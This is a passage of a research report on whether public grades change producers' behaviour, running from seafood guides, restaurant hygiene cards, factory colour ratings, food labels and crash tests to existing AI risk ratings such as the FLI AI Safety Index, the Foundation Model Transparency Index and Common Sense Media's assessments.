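A fleet that loses an American customer can often find another elsewhere. This is Jacquet and Pauly's main argument against relying on consumer campaigns. When they wrote, Asia was eating more than two thirds of the world's seafood, and very few shoppers there chose fish for environmental reasons. They expected demand to grow in Asia, Latin America and Africa, where eco-labels had little influence. Villas-Boas and Hallstein came to much the same view from their trial. They thought even the drop in sales of yellow-rated seafood was highly unlikely to mean that boats caught less of the fish the guide warned against, because the seafood trade is so international.

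Sellers can also relabel their fish instead of changing what they sell. Jacquet and Pauly describe Ecuadorian exporters who sold Pacific hake, an ocean fish caught with longlines, as farmed tilapia after demand for tilapia rose. After European campaigns against farmed shrimp, Thai exporters often sold their farmed shrimp as wild. Researchers tested the DNA of fish sold as red snapper in the United States and found that three quarters of it belonged to other species. A shopper who follows a guide in such a market may be rewarding a seller for mislabeling.

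Small fleets that can't afford to prove they fish sustainably may have their catch labeled "unsustainable" by default. A better grade doesn't reliably raise the price of fish, and certified fish has often failed to earn a premium. Market pressure alone has not improved the management of many fisheries enough, especially in developing countries.

Jacquet and Pauly would rather conservation groups put their effort into changing government policy. They want fewer boats, stronger rules and an end to "flags of convenience", under which a ship registers in a country that will not supervise it. They point out that commercial whaling ended because the public was revolted by it and governments agreed to a ban, not because of a campaign against buying whale oil.

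Supporters of the guides have some good answers to this critique. It came out before Whole Foods and others had begun to drop red-rated fish, so it is mostly about the effect of cards on shoppers. Some fish are also harder to sell elsewhere, and a fleet that depends on American buyers can't easily ship its catch to people who don't care about the ratings. Finally, public campaigns can lead to laws. Jacquet and Pauly themselves accept that informed shoppers are also voters, and in two of their examples campaigns and regulation worked together.

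In 1998 a campaign called Give Swordfish a Break began asking restaurants to stop serving North Atlantic swordfish. It also called for the United States to close swordfish nursery areas to fishing, which the government did in 2000. The population later rebounded. The closures protected the fish directly, so they explain the recovery at least as well as the restaurant boycott does. Worries about mercury may also have reduced demand.

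The other concerns Patagonian toothfish, which shops sell as Chilean sea bass. While running a boycott, the National Environmental Trust, an American campaign group, discovered that illegally caught toothfish was reaching the market before officials had cleared the paperwork. It lobbied the US government, which then began to require approval before the fish could be landed. It is unclear whether the boycott reduced sales of illegally caught toothfish, but it led the group to this loophole.

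### Louisiana shrimp and the turtle law

Seafood Watch put Louisiana shrimp on its red list in 2013 because a 1987 state law barred Louisiana's agents from enforcing federal rules that required shrimp boats to use turtle excluder devices. Sea turtles can drown in shrimp trawls, and the device is a grid inside the net that lets shrimp through to the back and steers turtles out of an opening. Louisiana repealed the law in July 2015, and Seafood Watch lifted the red listing at once.

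Among the fisheries discussed here, this is the clearest sign that a grade influenced someone with power over a fishery. The law had stood for more than 25 years and was gone two years after the red listing. The complaint was also unusually specific, so it was clear what change would satisfy the rater, and a single vote could make that change.

The timing doesn't prove that the grade alone led the legislature to act. Conservation groups had objected to the law for years, and the federal requirement had been in place throughout. The grade probably gave the shrimp industry a commercial reason to stop defending the law, since Whole Foods had just shown that a red rating could lead a shop to drop a supplier. If so, the rater influenced large buyers, the buyers influenced the industry, and the industry influenced the legislature. An individual shrimper could not have got off the list, even with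 a perfect net, because the problem was a state law.

The red listing also ended before anyone could have measured an increase in turtle numbers. The repeal allowed state agents to check nets, but showing whether more boats then carried working devices would require inspection records from before and after 2015. Boats that already followed the federal rule had nothing to change. The red listing contributed to stronger enforcement powers and may have improved fishing practices, but the repeal is evidence only of the stronger powers.

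### Chilean salmon and the antibiotics pledge

Salmon farmers in Chile use antibiotics heavily to fight bacterial disease, and heavy use can breed resistant bacteria. Their fish had a red rating, and the farmers pledged to halve their antibiotic use by 2025 to earn a yellow one. They named the better rating as their goal, so there is less doubt than in Louisiana that the rating influenced their decision.

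But a pledge requires little of a company when it is made. Without the figures for 2025, the case shows that a grade can get an industry to make a promise, not that it can change how the industry farms. The figure to check is the amount of antibiotic per tonne of salmon, because the total also falls when farmers produce fewer fish. Even if the amount per tonne halved, the grade might not be the cause. Farmers use less when a good vaccine arrives or a bad disease year ends, and they have their own reasons to want smaller drug bills. Importers who ask for salmon raised with fewer drugs also encourage farmers to use less, whether or not those importers look at the colour rating.

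Unlike most responses to a grade, the target has a number and a date, so an outsider can check whether the farmers met it, and they cannot claim success by pointing to a new policy or committee.

### American lobster and the lawsuit

Lobster fishers in Maine instead fought the red rating they had received in September 2022 over whale entanglement. Seafood Watch downgraded 13 other American and Canadian fisheries that use fixed vertical lines at the same time, according to the Conservation Law Foundation, which filed a brief supporting the aquarium.

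Retailers' withdrawal of Gulf of Maine lobster was the kind of choice editing that seafood guides are meant to produce, but the rating was not its only cause. In November 2022 the Marine Stewardship Council announced that it was suspending the fishery's certificate, also over whale protection, and Whole Foods then paused its purchases. A chain that accepts either a certificate or a decent rating has no reason to drop a product until the product has lost both.

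The effect on fishers' income is even harder to isolate. ABA Journal's *Lobster defamation case wades into free speech concerns at 1st Circuit* repeats a report that the price of lobster fell by 40% after the red rating. But prices had been at a record high in 2021 and were already falling before the rating came out in autumn 2022. A fair test would compare lobster with similar luxury seafood that wasn't downgraded, or compare Maine lobster sold to chains that follow Seafood Watch with lobster sold to other buyers.

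The defamation suit that followed was mostly about whom the rating described. The aquarium asked the federal district court in Maine to dismiss the case, but Judge John Woodcock refused in an 85-page opinion in February 2025, according to Stavis in *Maine Lobster Dispute Reaches Boiling Point*. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which backed the aquarium, says he reasoned that the aquarium had not singled out any of the 5,600 people who fish for lobster in Maine, but what it wrote applied to all of them, so each could say it was about him or her.

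The appeals court in Boston unanimously rejected that reasoning in October 2026. Simpson explains that the law bars group claims unless a statement is "of and concerning" particular members, which the lobster plaintiffs had not shown. The largest of them, the Maine Lobstermen's Association, represents only about 1,200 of the state's lobster fishers. At the July hearing, Judge Seth Aframe had worried that under the district court's approach, the wider the group, "the more it feels like everybody can sue."

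In older American cases, whether members of an insulted group could sue depended on the group's size and on whether readers could tell who was meant. Turley, a law professor, recalls a 1952 decision about a book that had insulted the staff of a Dallas department store. The court let the 25 salesmen go to trial but not the 382 saleswomen, because there were too many of them. In another case, about 100 employees could sue over a claim of disability fraud because a document accompanying the claim listed each of them by name and address.

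The court found that these plaintiffs could not sue, so it did not decide whether the red rating was fair. The fishers' lawyer, Kevin Lipson, accused the aquarium of hiding evidence that favoured the industry. Conservation groups say that lobster and crab gear both endanger whales, and Whittle reports that government agencies have acknowledged that entanglement is a critical threat.

The lobster industry had more success with politicians than with judges. In December 2022, about three months after the red rating, Congress delayed new federal whale rules for lobster boats until the end of 2028, with strong support from Maine's delegation. Louisiana's politicians had responded to a red rating by tightening enforcement of turtle protection. Cost probably explains much of the difference. Shrimpers who obeyed federal law already had turtle devices in their nets, so giving up the state law cost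 them nothing. Lobster fishers would have to pay for new gear or stay out of some waters for part of the year, and losing some customers because of a red rating may still be cheaper.

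## What did producers do in other industries that were graded in public?

Cleaning a restaurant kitchen costs far less than buying new gear for a lobster boat, and health inspectors come back every few months. Economists have also used inspection and hospital records to try to separate the changes producers made from changes in what customers bought, something nobody has managed to do for fish. Researchers have looked for similar evidence on factories, packaged food and cars.

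### Letter grades in restaurant windows

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station showed three evenings of hidden-camera footage from dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county's supervisors voted unanimously to require restaurants to display their inspection grades. The rule took effect on 16 January 1998. Inspectors had scored restaurants for years, but few customers knew the results. Under the new rule, a score of 90 or more earned an A, 80 to 89 a B and 70 to 79 a C, and a restaurant with a lower score got a card showing the number. Inspectors started at 100 and took off fixed amounts, such as five points for food at the wrong temperature and three for signs of cockroaches.

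Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), combined the county's inspections from 1996 to 1998 with sales-tax records for 13,544 restaurants. The average score rose from about 75 to about 90, but most of the rise came from changes to the inspection rather than cleaner kitchens. The county dropped a subjective part of the inspection in July 1997, which added about 8 points, and another change in March 1998 added about 2. Jin and Leslie credit requiring restaurants to display their grades with 4.4 points, or 5.3%.

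Some cities in the county were slower to adopt the rule. Restaurants there received the same cards but didn't have to display them, and their scores still rose by 3.25 points. The restaurants may have been preparing for display to become compulsory.

The cards also affected revenue. Before 1998, a restaurant's revenue didn't change when its hygiene score did. When restaurants had to display their cards, revenue rose by 5.7% at those with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by about 1% at those with a C. An average restaurant took in about $260,000 a year, so an A was worth nearly $15,000.

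Scores can also rise because inspectors become more lenient. Before the cards, the scores formed a smooth curve, but afterwards there was a sharp spike at exactly 90, the lowest score that earns an A. Jin and Leslie think the most likely explanation is that inspectors overlooked a violation when a restaurant was a point or two short. So they looked separately at faults in the building, such as poor ventilation, bad lighting and damaged walls, which an inspector can't easily ignore because the next inspector will see them too. These violations fell by 19%, which is the study's best evidence that restaurants made real changes.

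### Cleaner kitchens or choosier diners?

Jin and Leslie's most influential result was a 20% fall in hospital admissions for foodborne illness. Even if that fall was real, it might have come entirely from diners leaving dirty restaurants for clean ones. To separate the two effects, they wrote the risk of a restaurant meal as:

risk = sA(pA + θ) + sB(pB + θ) + sC(pC + θ)

In each district, sA, sB and sC are the shares of restaurant spending that go to the cleanest, middling and dirtiest restaurants. Before the cards, the chances that a meal in each group puts someone in hospital are pA, pB and pC, and θ is the change in those chances after the cards arrive. If diners only switch restaurants, the shares change but θ stays at zero. If kitchens become safer, θ is negative.

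Customers switching to cleaner kitchens can reduce illness substantially, even if no kitchen gets cleaner. Suppose the risk of illness is 1, 2 and 4 per million meals in the cleanest, middle and dirtiest groups. If customers split their spending equally among the groups, the average risk is 2.33 per million. If the split changes to 50%, 30% and 20%, the average falls to 1.9, a drop of almost a fifth.

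Jin and Leslie used the revenue figures to estimate how much of the fall came from switching. They concluded that switching could not explain all of it and that restaurants had become safer. But when they used a model to compare the risks of eating out and eating at home, they found that both had fallen by about the same amount. They attributed the improvement at home to supermarkets, which inspectors also graded. Anything else that made food safer across the region would have produced the same pattern in their data.

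### A salmonella outbreak before the grades

Contaminated eggs may have been the real cause. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) extended the hospital records to cover 1983 to 2009 and added decades of illness reports that doctors and laboratories must file by law. These showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history hit the south of the state in the mid-1990s. Its main source appears to have been a single large egg ranch. Egg producers responded with testing, vaccination and stricter safety rules, and the outbreak was fading as Los Angeles introduced its cards.

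Neighbouring Orange County had the same outbreak but no restaurant grades. These are the salmonella cases reported per 100,000 people:

| Year | Los Angeles County | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (Los Angeles starts grading) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues then ran Jin and Leslie's model on the other Southern California counties as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998, though none had. The model showed foodborne hospital admissions falling by about 24% there, compared with 27% in Los Angeles. When Ho and colleagues compared Los Angeles with its southern neighbours, the estimated effect of the grades was close to zero, although the margin of error was wide enough to include a fall of about 10%.

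Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their result in a reply to *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. They found that admissions in Los Angeles did fall sharply compared with central and northern California, but accepted that the difference from the rest of Southern California was not significant. They suggested that the Los Angeles rule might have improved hygiene in nearby counties too. That is possible, but the egg outbreak better explains why salmonella was already falling before anyone proposed the cards, and why it fell twice as fast in Orange County as in Los Angeles in 1998.

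The critics did not re-examine the inspection scores or revenue figures, so the cards probably did get Los Angeles restaurants to fix some things, and higher revenue gave them a reason to. But there is no good evidence that fewer people fell ill as a result.

### Later tests of restaurant grades

King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, introduced its food safety ratings area by area in random order, so areas with ratings could be compared with areas still waiting for them. *Feasible Policy Evaluation by Design* (Handan-Nader, Ho and Elias, 2020) found no appreciable effect on foodborne illness. Such illness is rare and comes in bursts, so the trial could have missed a small benefit.

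New York City's restaurant letter grades coincided with a decline in salmonella infections, according to Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018). But compared with a weighted mix of other places, the city's decline is too small to distinguish from chance.

Detroit's scheme is closer to a traffic light. Its restaurants have had to display colour-coded placards since 1 October 2024. Gurung, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Dining with Confidence*, compared the city with 37 other municipalities over the first year. They estimate that the placards reduced violations by 0.369 per inspection (standard error 0.176), which is only just statistically significant. As in Los Angeles, the inspectors who count the violations know how a bad result will harm the restaurant.

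Many restaurant studies can't separate improvements in kitchens from changes in how inspectors marked them. In Los Angeles, the share of restaurants with an A rose from 58% at the start of grading to 83% by 2003, according to the Transparency Policy Project, but that rise alone doesn't show how much the kitchens improved. Ho examined more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions for *Fudging the Nudge* (2012) and found that New York's inspectors differed so much from one another that the grades were unreliable.

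The way a grade is displayed also matters. For *Digitizing Disclosure* (2020), Dai and Luca worked with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco to put hygiene scores on restaurants' pages. Customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% compared with higher-scoring ones. A warning shown only on the worst restaurants' pages reduced those intentions by a further 9%. Restaurants that received a warning were also less likely to get a second one, so some of them probably improved their hygiene.

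Wales has required food businesses to display their hygiene ratings since 2013. Ten years later, 71% of them held the top rating of 5, according to Food Safety Magazine's *Mandatory Food Hygiene Rating Display Has Driven Drastic Improvement Among Welsh Businesses*. The figures have no comparison group, so they can't establish the title's claim that mandatory display drove the improvement. In England, where display is voluntary, one business told the Food Standards Agency that it displayed its sticker when it had a 5 and took it down when it dropped to a 3.

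### Indonesia's factory colours

Indonesia's environment agency began grading factories on water pollution in 1995, under a programme called PROPER. Few people buy directly from a factory such as a pulp mill, so the public is less able to avoid one with a bad grade than diners are to avoid a restaurant with a C. Blue factories met the legal limits, and green and gold ones did better than the law required. Red factories fell short, and black ones had made no serious effort to control their pollution. About two thirds of the first 187 factories were red or black. The agency first named only the handful of green ones, and gave the rest about six months to improve before it published their colours.

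*Public disclosure of industrial pollution* (García, Sterner and Afsah, 2007) estimates that factories responded to being graded in public by cutting organic water pollution by about 32% on two standard measures. The cuts began immediately and continued over the following months, and the factories with the worst records responded most. Shoppers played almost no part, so switching between products can't explain the fall. But some of the pollution data came from the factories themselves, so part of the reported improvement may not have been real.

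Blackman, Afsah and Ratunanda surveyed factory managers for *How Do Public Disclosure Pollution Control Programs Work?* (2004) and found that the programme worked largely by giving them information about their own emissions and how to cut them. Many had not known how much their factories polluted. A red or black grade also exposed a factory to its neighbours and the press as a lawbreaker, and a regulator published the grades.

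### Food labels and recipes

Food labels allow a more direct comparison of the two effects, because researchers can measure both what people eat and what is in the packet. *A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors and Industry Practices* (Shangguan et al., 2019) pooled 60 studies. Labels cut people's calorie intake by 6.6% and their fat intake by 10.6%. Manufacturers cut the sodium in labelled products by 8.9% and artificial trans fat by 64.3%.

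The cut in trans fat is the largest change by producers in this evidence, but the figure comes from only a few studies. Doctors and lawyers were also attacking trans fat at the time, and some places had banned it, so the label was not the only cause. The same analysis found no clear change in the calories or saturated fat in products. Food companies could replace trans fat with other oils without customers noticing much, whereas cutting the calories in a biscuit changes it noticeably.

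Chile's warning labels work more like a red grade. Since 2016, packaged foods have had to carry a black octagon for each limit they exceed on sugar, salt, saturated fat or energy. *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies* (Barahona, Otero and Otero, 2023) reports that sugar and calorie intake fell by 7% to 9%. Part of the drop came from shoppers, who mostly switched to a healthier product of the same type, such as a different breakfast cereal.

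The rest came from manufacturers, many of whom changed their recipes to bring their products just below a limit. Barahona and his co-authors modeled both sides of the market and found that consumers gained more from the labels because companies had reformulated. The cluster of products just under Chile's limits resembles the spike at 90 in Los Angeles, but in Chile the manufacturers had actually removed sugar. Once a product was under the limit, they had little reason to remove more.

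### Crash tests that became harder

Two American organisations publish crash ratings for cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, a government agency, awards up to five stars. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a non-profit traditionally funded by insurers, rates a car's performance in each test as good, acceptable, marginal or poor, and gives the best cars a "Top Safety Pick" badge.

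Both started in the 1990s with a single frontal crash test and have added to it since, as Liu, Ranjan and Shiller (2020) describe in *Are Coarse Ratings Fine?*. The agency introduced a side crash test in 1996 and a measure of rollover risk in 2000, then tightened its thresholds and added a pole crash test in 2011. The institute added a side crash test in 2003, a roof test in 2009 and, in 2012, a harder frontal test in which only the driver's-side quarter of the car's front hits the barrier. It also changes the criteria for its badge in most years. Ratings stop distinguishing between cars if they aren't updated in these ways, and most cars now earn four or five of the agency's stars despite its updates.

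By 2016, according to the institute, 13 manufacturers had responded to the 2012 test by changing the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three quarters of those then earned a good rating. These figures count changes to the vehicles themselves and don't depend on what buyers did.

But the manufacturers had worked on what the test measured. In 2016 the institute crashed seven small sport utility vehicles on the passenger's side. All seven had a good rating for the driver's side, but only one did well enough to earn a good rating for the passenger's side. The institute added a passenger-side test the following year. A rater that expects producers to improve only what it measures can encourage further improvements by adding tests, as long as it can afford to keep doing so.

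### Why a colour can do more than a score

A coarse grade, one with only a few levels, loses information, since a restaurant that scores 90 gets the same A as one that scores 100. But it can give some producers a stronger reason to improve than an exact score would.

Suppose customers will pay a company $2 million more for each extra point of safety they can see, and each point costs the company $3 million. If the rater publishes exact scores, no company improves. Now suppose the rater publishes only a green grade for 90 points or more, and green products are on average 10 points safer than the others. Customers will then pay $20 million more for green. A company with 86 points can reach green for $12 million, so it does. A company with 80 would have to spend $30 million, so it stays at 80. A company with 95 earns nothing extra for its last five points, and may drop to 90 if that saves money.

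Liu and colleagues make the same argument about cars. A threshold leads producers just below it to try harder, but can lead those above it to try less. Adding more grades gives the better producers something to aim for, but makes each step worth less. If the rater sets the threshold too low, nearly everyone reaches it without trying, and if it is too high, most give up.

*Grading exams* (Dubey and Geanakoplos, 2010) shows that when students care mainly about their rank, letter grades often make them work harder than exact marks do. If these students differ widely in ability, the best fixed scale is always coarse. AI companies that compete for prestige may be more like these students than like restaurants.

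Another reason for coarse grades is unrelated to effort. In *Coarse Grades*, Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018) assume that producers cannot change their quality but can choose whether to apply for a grade. Suppose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and applying costs the equivalent of 0.4 points of quality. Buyers assume that an ungraded product has the average quality of all products whose producers did not apply.

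With exact grades, a producer of quality x gains x − 0.4 by applying and x/2 by staying out. The two are equal at x = 0.8, so only the top fifth apply. With a pass mark of 0.5, buyers expect a quality of 0.75 from producers that pass and 0.25 from the rest. That difference of 0.5 exceeds the 0.4 cost of applying, so the whole top half applies. Buyers learn less about each applicant, but their average squared error across the market falls by about half, from 0.043 to 0.021.

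This fits Harbaugh and Rasmusen's finding that only 5 of 174 voluntary eco-labels gave exact or finely divided grades, while all five compulsory ones did. A rater that depends on companies to hand over their test results might need coarse grades to get them to take part, unlike a seafood guide that can grade a fishery without its consent.

Buyers, though, may do better with exact scores. Liu and colleagues estimated how likely a driver was to die in each car, and simulated what people would buy if they saw that figure instead of stars and badges. In the simulation, deaths fell by 7.4%, or about 1,850 a year in the United States, only because people chose different cars. Carmakers might invest less in safety under such a rating, but Liu and colleagues judge that the drop would have to be large to cancel the gain. A rater can get some of the benefits of both approaches by publishing the exact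 score beside a colour that producers can aim for, as the Energy Star scheme for appliances does with its badge and energy figures.

### Where producers responded

Five conditions recur in the cases where producers changed what they made. Most of these programmes had several of the conditions at once, and nobody has tested each one separately, so their relative importance is uncertain.

Producers did the most when the fix was cheap compared with the reward. A restaurant could repair a vent for much less than the $15,000 a year that an A might bring in, and a food company could switch to a different oil. Changing a car's structure is expensive, but a carmaker redesigns its models every few years anyway and spreads the cost over all the cars it sells.

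They also knew exactly what would improve the grade. Los Angeles published a deduction for each fault, Chile published a limit for each nutrient, and the crash testers published a limit for how far a door pillar may bend inwards. The quality of child care is harder to measure. Jin and Leslie cite a study by Chipty and Witte which found that a free service with information on child care quality and prices did not raise quality. The vagueness of the measure may not have been the only reason, because parents also had to seek out the service.

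Another condition was that producers could expect a new grade soon. A producer that has to wait five years to be graded again gets little reward for improving in the first year. Los Angeles inspected each restaurant about twice a year and, from late 1998, let owners pay $161 for an extra inspection if they thought they had fixed the problem.

It also helped to show the grade where people made the decision, such as on the restaurant's door, the front of the packet or the Yelp page. The Indonesian programme had nothing comparable for shoppers, but there the factory managers made the decisions, and the agency sent them the results.

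Government agencies issued most of these grades. Los Angeles could close a restaurant after two very low scores in a row, and Indonesia's agency graded factories against legal limits. The exception is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which can't order a carmaker to do anything but can buy a car and crash it without asking the manufacturer. An AI rater can likewise test any model on public sale, but it needs the developer's permission to test one the company has not released.

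## Which public ratings of AI risk exist, and how do they reach a grade?

Some AI raters test the product itself, as crash testers do, by sending prompts to a model that anyone can use and grading the answers. Others grade the developer's documents, such as its policies, test reports and answers to questionnaires. Depending on the scheme, the result is a letter, score, risk level or colour for a company, product, model or specialised scientific tool. None of the main schemes gives every leading AI model a single green, yellow or red grade of the kind Seafood Watch gives fish.

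### Letter grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades nine AI developers from A+ to F in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). This fourth edition came out in July 2026 and uses evidence gathered up to 3 June. The previous edition came out in December 2025. In early December 2026, the institute still listed the July edition as its latest.

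The unit of assessment is the company, so all of a developer's models share one grade. Reviewers consider 37 indicators in six domains:

| Domain | Indicators | Examples | Best grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Dangerous-capability evaluations; outside testing before release | C+ (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind) |
| Current harms | 9 | Benchmark scores; safety incidents; military use | B- (Anthropic) |
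| Safety frameworks | 4 | Measurable thresholds; clear responsibility for risk | B- (Anthropic) |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling future systems | D+ (Anthropic, OpenAI) |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Company structure; whistleblower protection | B (Anthropic) |
| Information sharing | 10 | Incident reporting; positions on safety laws | B+ (Anthropic) |

The institute's staff collect evidence from company documents, research papers, benchmark results and news reports. They also send each company a survey, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered this time. Seven outside experts then read the evidence, among them Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. The experts give each company a letter in the domains they know about, and decide for themselves how much each indicator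 matters. The letters convert to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ and 4.0 for an A down to 0 for an F. The institute averages the experts' grades within each domain, then averages the domains:

overall score = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + D5 + D6) / 6

The domains count equally, but existential safety has four indicators and information sharing has ten. If the experts weight all indicators within a domain equally, each one on existential safety counts 2.5 times as much as each one on information sharing.

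A plain average also lets high grades in some domains offset a failing one. A company with an A in five domains and an F in the sixth would score 3.33, which is a B+. The index has no equivalent of the critical score that gives a whole fishery a red rating.

Anthropic scored highest, with 2.66 (C+). OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) each got a C, and Meta (1.32) got a D+. Two Chinese companies, Z.ai (0.88) and Alibaba Cloud (0.87), each got a D-. America's xAI (0.65), China's DeepSeek (0.47) and France's Mistral (0.33) each got an F.

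The scorecard appears to round down, so a company needs at least 2.3 for a C+ and 2.7 for a B-. Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04, and OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02, although one passage of the report gives OpenAI's grade as a C+. If one of the seven experts had graded OpenAI a full letter higher in one domain, its overall score would have risen by about 0.024, roughly what it needed for a C+. The gap between a C+ and a C is therefore much less reliable than the gap between a C+ and an F. The institute keeps the experts' individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C reflects agreement or a split between As and Fs.

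### What the experts marked down

The companies scored worst on existential safety, which covers extreme risks from future systems that match or exceed human abilities. Six of the nine got an F. The experts found that even the leading companies had no explicit strategy. They scored these companies above the rest for their research and their support for outside researchers.

In risk assessment, no company had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model under review. Such a trial measures how much a model helps people with a dangerous task by comparing those who use it with those who don't. Almost no company had an independent body check its safety evaluations. Only OpenAI disclosed when outside testing took place relative to use by its own staff, and it said the testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. This disclosure allowed the experts to criticise OpenAI's timing,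 while they lacked the same information about other companies.

Five companies had published a safety framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The experts complained that these frameworks rarely include numerical thresholds, and that OpenAI's leadership can override the company's safety advisory group. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had no framework but still got a D- in this domain because they had signed voluntary commitments and employed safety teams.

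Incidents also lowered grades. xAI's F in current harms partly reflects reports that people used its chatbot, Grok, to generate sexual images of minors. OpenAI did well on benchmarks, but the experts also considered a lawsuit over a user's suicide.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies tell it and often can't distinguish poor safety work from poor disclosure. It doesn't grade how well developers protect their model weights from theft, because they rarely publish that information. Two of the ten information-sharing indicators reflect a company's relationship with the rater or its politics rather than how safely it builds its models. One records whether the company answered the institute's survey, and the other whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. These two indicators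 have only a small effect on the total.

### A hundred questions about disclosure

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) also rates companies, and leaves out expert opinion as far as possible. Researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT scored 13 companies on what they disclose about their flagship foundation model, a large general-purpose model on which other products are built. They used 100 indicators, of which 34 concern what went into the model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern what happens after release. A company earns one point for each adequate disclosure, and its score is the total.

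The researchers contacted 23 companies. Seven wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports on six others, including Anthropic, Mistral and xAI. The remaining ten, among them Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, got no score. Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator. They agreed 89.4% of the time and settled the other 138 cases by discussion.

Each company then had a week to make an initial response to its scores. Corrections and new disclosures at this stage raised scores by an average of 9.7 points, and AI21 Labs gained 19. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that a high score therefore partly reflects the effort a company puts into dealing with the researchers.

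The 2025 edition took a year to produce. For the six companies that had sent no report, the researchers also tried an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude. On average, the agent found information that people had missed on 13 indicators per company and missed information that people had found on 8. Some of what it found was irrelevant, so people still had to check everything. A rater will probably need this kind of help to keep up with new models, though using one rated company's model to research its competitors could look like a conflict of interest.

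The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM got 95, followed by the business software company Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. Anthropic got 46, while xAI and the image company Midjourney came last with 14 each. IBM was the only company to describe its training data in enough detail for outsiders to replicate it, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). The average was 58 a year earlier, but the researchers had since made the test harder and replaced more than half of the indicators.

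These results describe the companies' flagship models as of May 2025, such as Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. The scores measure disclosure rather than risk, so a developer earns a point for publishing a risk evaluation whatever the evaluation found. Only 15 of the 100 indicators are in the groups on risks and on measures to reduce them. A company can also earn a point by explaining that it doesn't have a piece of information and naming the supplier that does. IBM's score of 95 means that outsiders can find out a great deal about its model, which helps them judge its risks but doesn't make the model safe.

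### Risk levels for products that children use

Common Sense Media, an American non-profit known for reviewing films and games for parents, rates finished AI products, so two products built on the same model can get different ratings. Its *How we conduct AI risk assessments* describes how researchers test products as children and teenagers would use them. Where possible, they open accounts as children, with the age protections switched on. They play curious, vulnerable or provocative teenagers, and often repeat a prompt because the same model can give different answers.

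The researchers rate each product against eight principles, such as keeping children safe, supporting human connection and using data responsibly. The five risk levels are Minimal, Low, Moderate, High and Unacceptable. For each harm they document, the researchers judge how likely it is and how bad the consequence would be, and look up the level in a table:

| How likely the harm is | Negligible consequence | Limited | Considerable | Significant | Severe |
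|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | Minimal | Minimal | Low | Moderate | High |
| Infrequent or occasional | Minimal | Low | Moderate | High | Unacceptable |
| Probable or expected | Low | Moderate | High | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |

Suppose a chatbot occasionally writes a pupil's whole essay when the pupil asked for help with one paragraph, and the researchers judge the consequence to be limited. The column for "limited" and the row for "occasional" meet at Low. Suppose the chatbot also infrequently fails to notice when a teenager says that they plan to kill themselves. That consequence is severe, so the rating is Unacceptable. If the developer made such failures unlikely, the rating would still be High, the lowest a severe harm can receive.

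A severe harm that happens often enough determines the overall rating by itself. The rating isn't an average of the eight principles, because an average would let good results elsewhere offset a failure that could kill someone. The critical score in the seafood method is similar, but the researchers here have more discretion. The published method gives no numerical boundary between "unlikely" and "infrequent", and it describes the ratings as the judgement of researchers and advisers, not the output of a formula. The researchers also consider how many children use the product and whether families can switch off a risky feature.

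Common Sense Media calls its most serious categories Red Lines. They currently include helping with suicide or self-harm, sexual exploitation of minors, access to dangerous substances, disordered eating, and reinforcing delusional beliefs. The researchers set a minimum standard for each test. A product must currently detect at least 95% of clear crisis disclosures, so one that just passes could still miss one in twenty.

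The makers of some rated products help pay for this work. Common Sense Media says it keeps full editorial control. It shows companies its findings before publication and considers factual corrections, but doesn't let them edit or approve the result. The car insurers who traditionally funded crash tests save money when cars become safer, whereas an AI company that funds its own rater benefits from a good rating even if the product doesn't deserve it.

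The ratings come out one product at a time, with no annual edition. They cover current harms to children and deliberately exclude possible future harms. A Low rating would be little evidence of whether the underlying model could help a skilled attacker break into a company's network.

### Red and amber for biological tools

Only a few AI ratings use colours. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes an index that the American research organisation produced with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. The index covers specialised models that do tasks such as designing proteins or predicting how a virus will mutate. These tools can speed up drug and vaccine development, but Zakaria (2026) warns in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that people could also use them to develop new pathogens or get around existing countermeasures.

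The index rates each tool on how much its capabilities would help someone misuse it, how mature it is, and how easy it is to obtain. Of the 57 advanced tools it covers, 13 are red, meaning high concern. Several of these can predict mutations that might help a pandemic virus evade people's immunity. Another 15 are amber, meaning they should get case-by-case follow-up.

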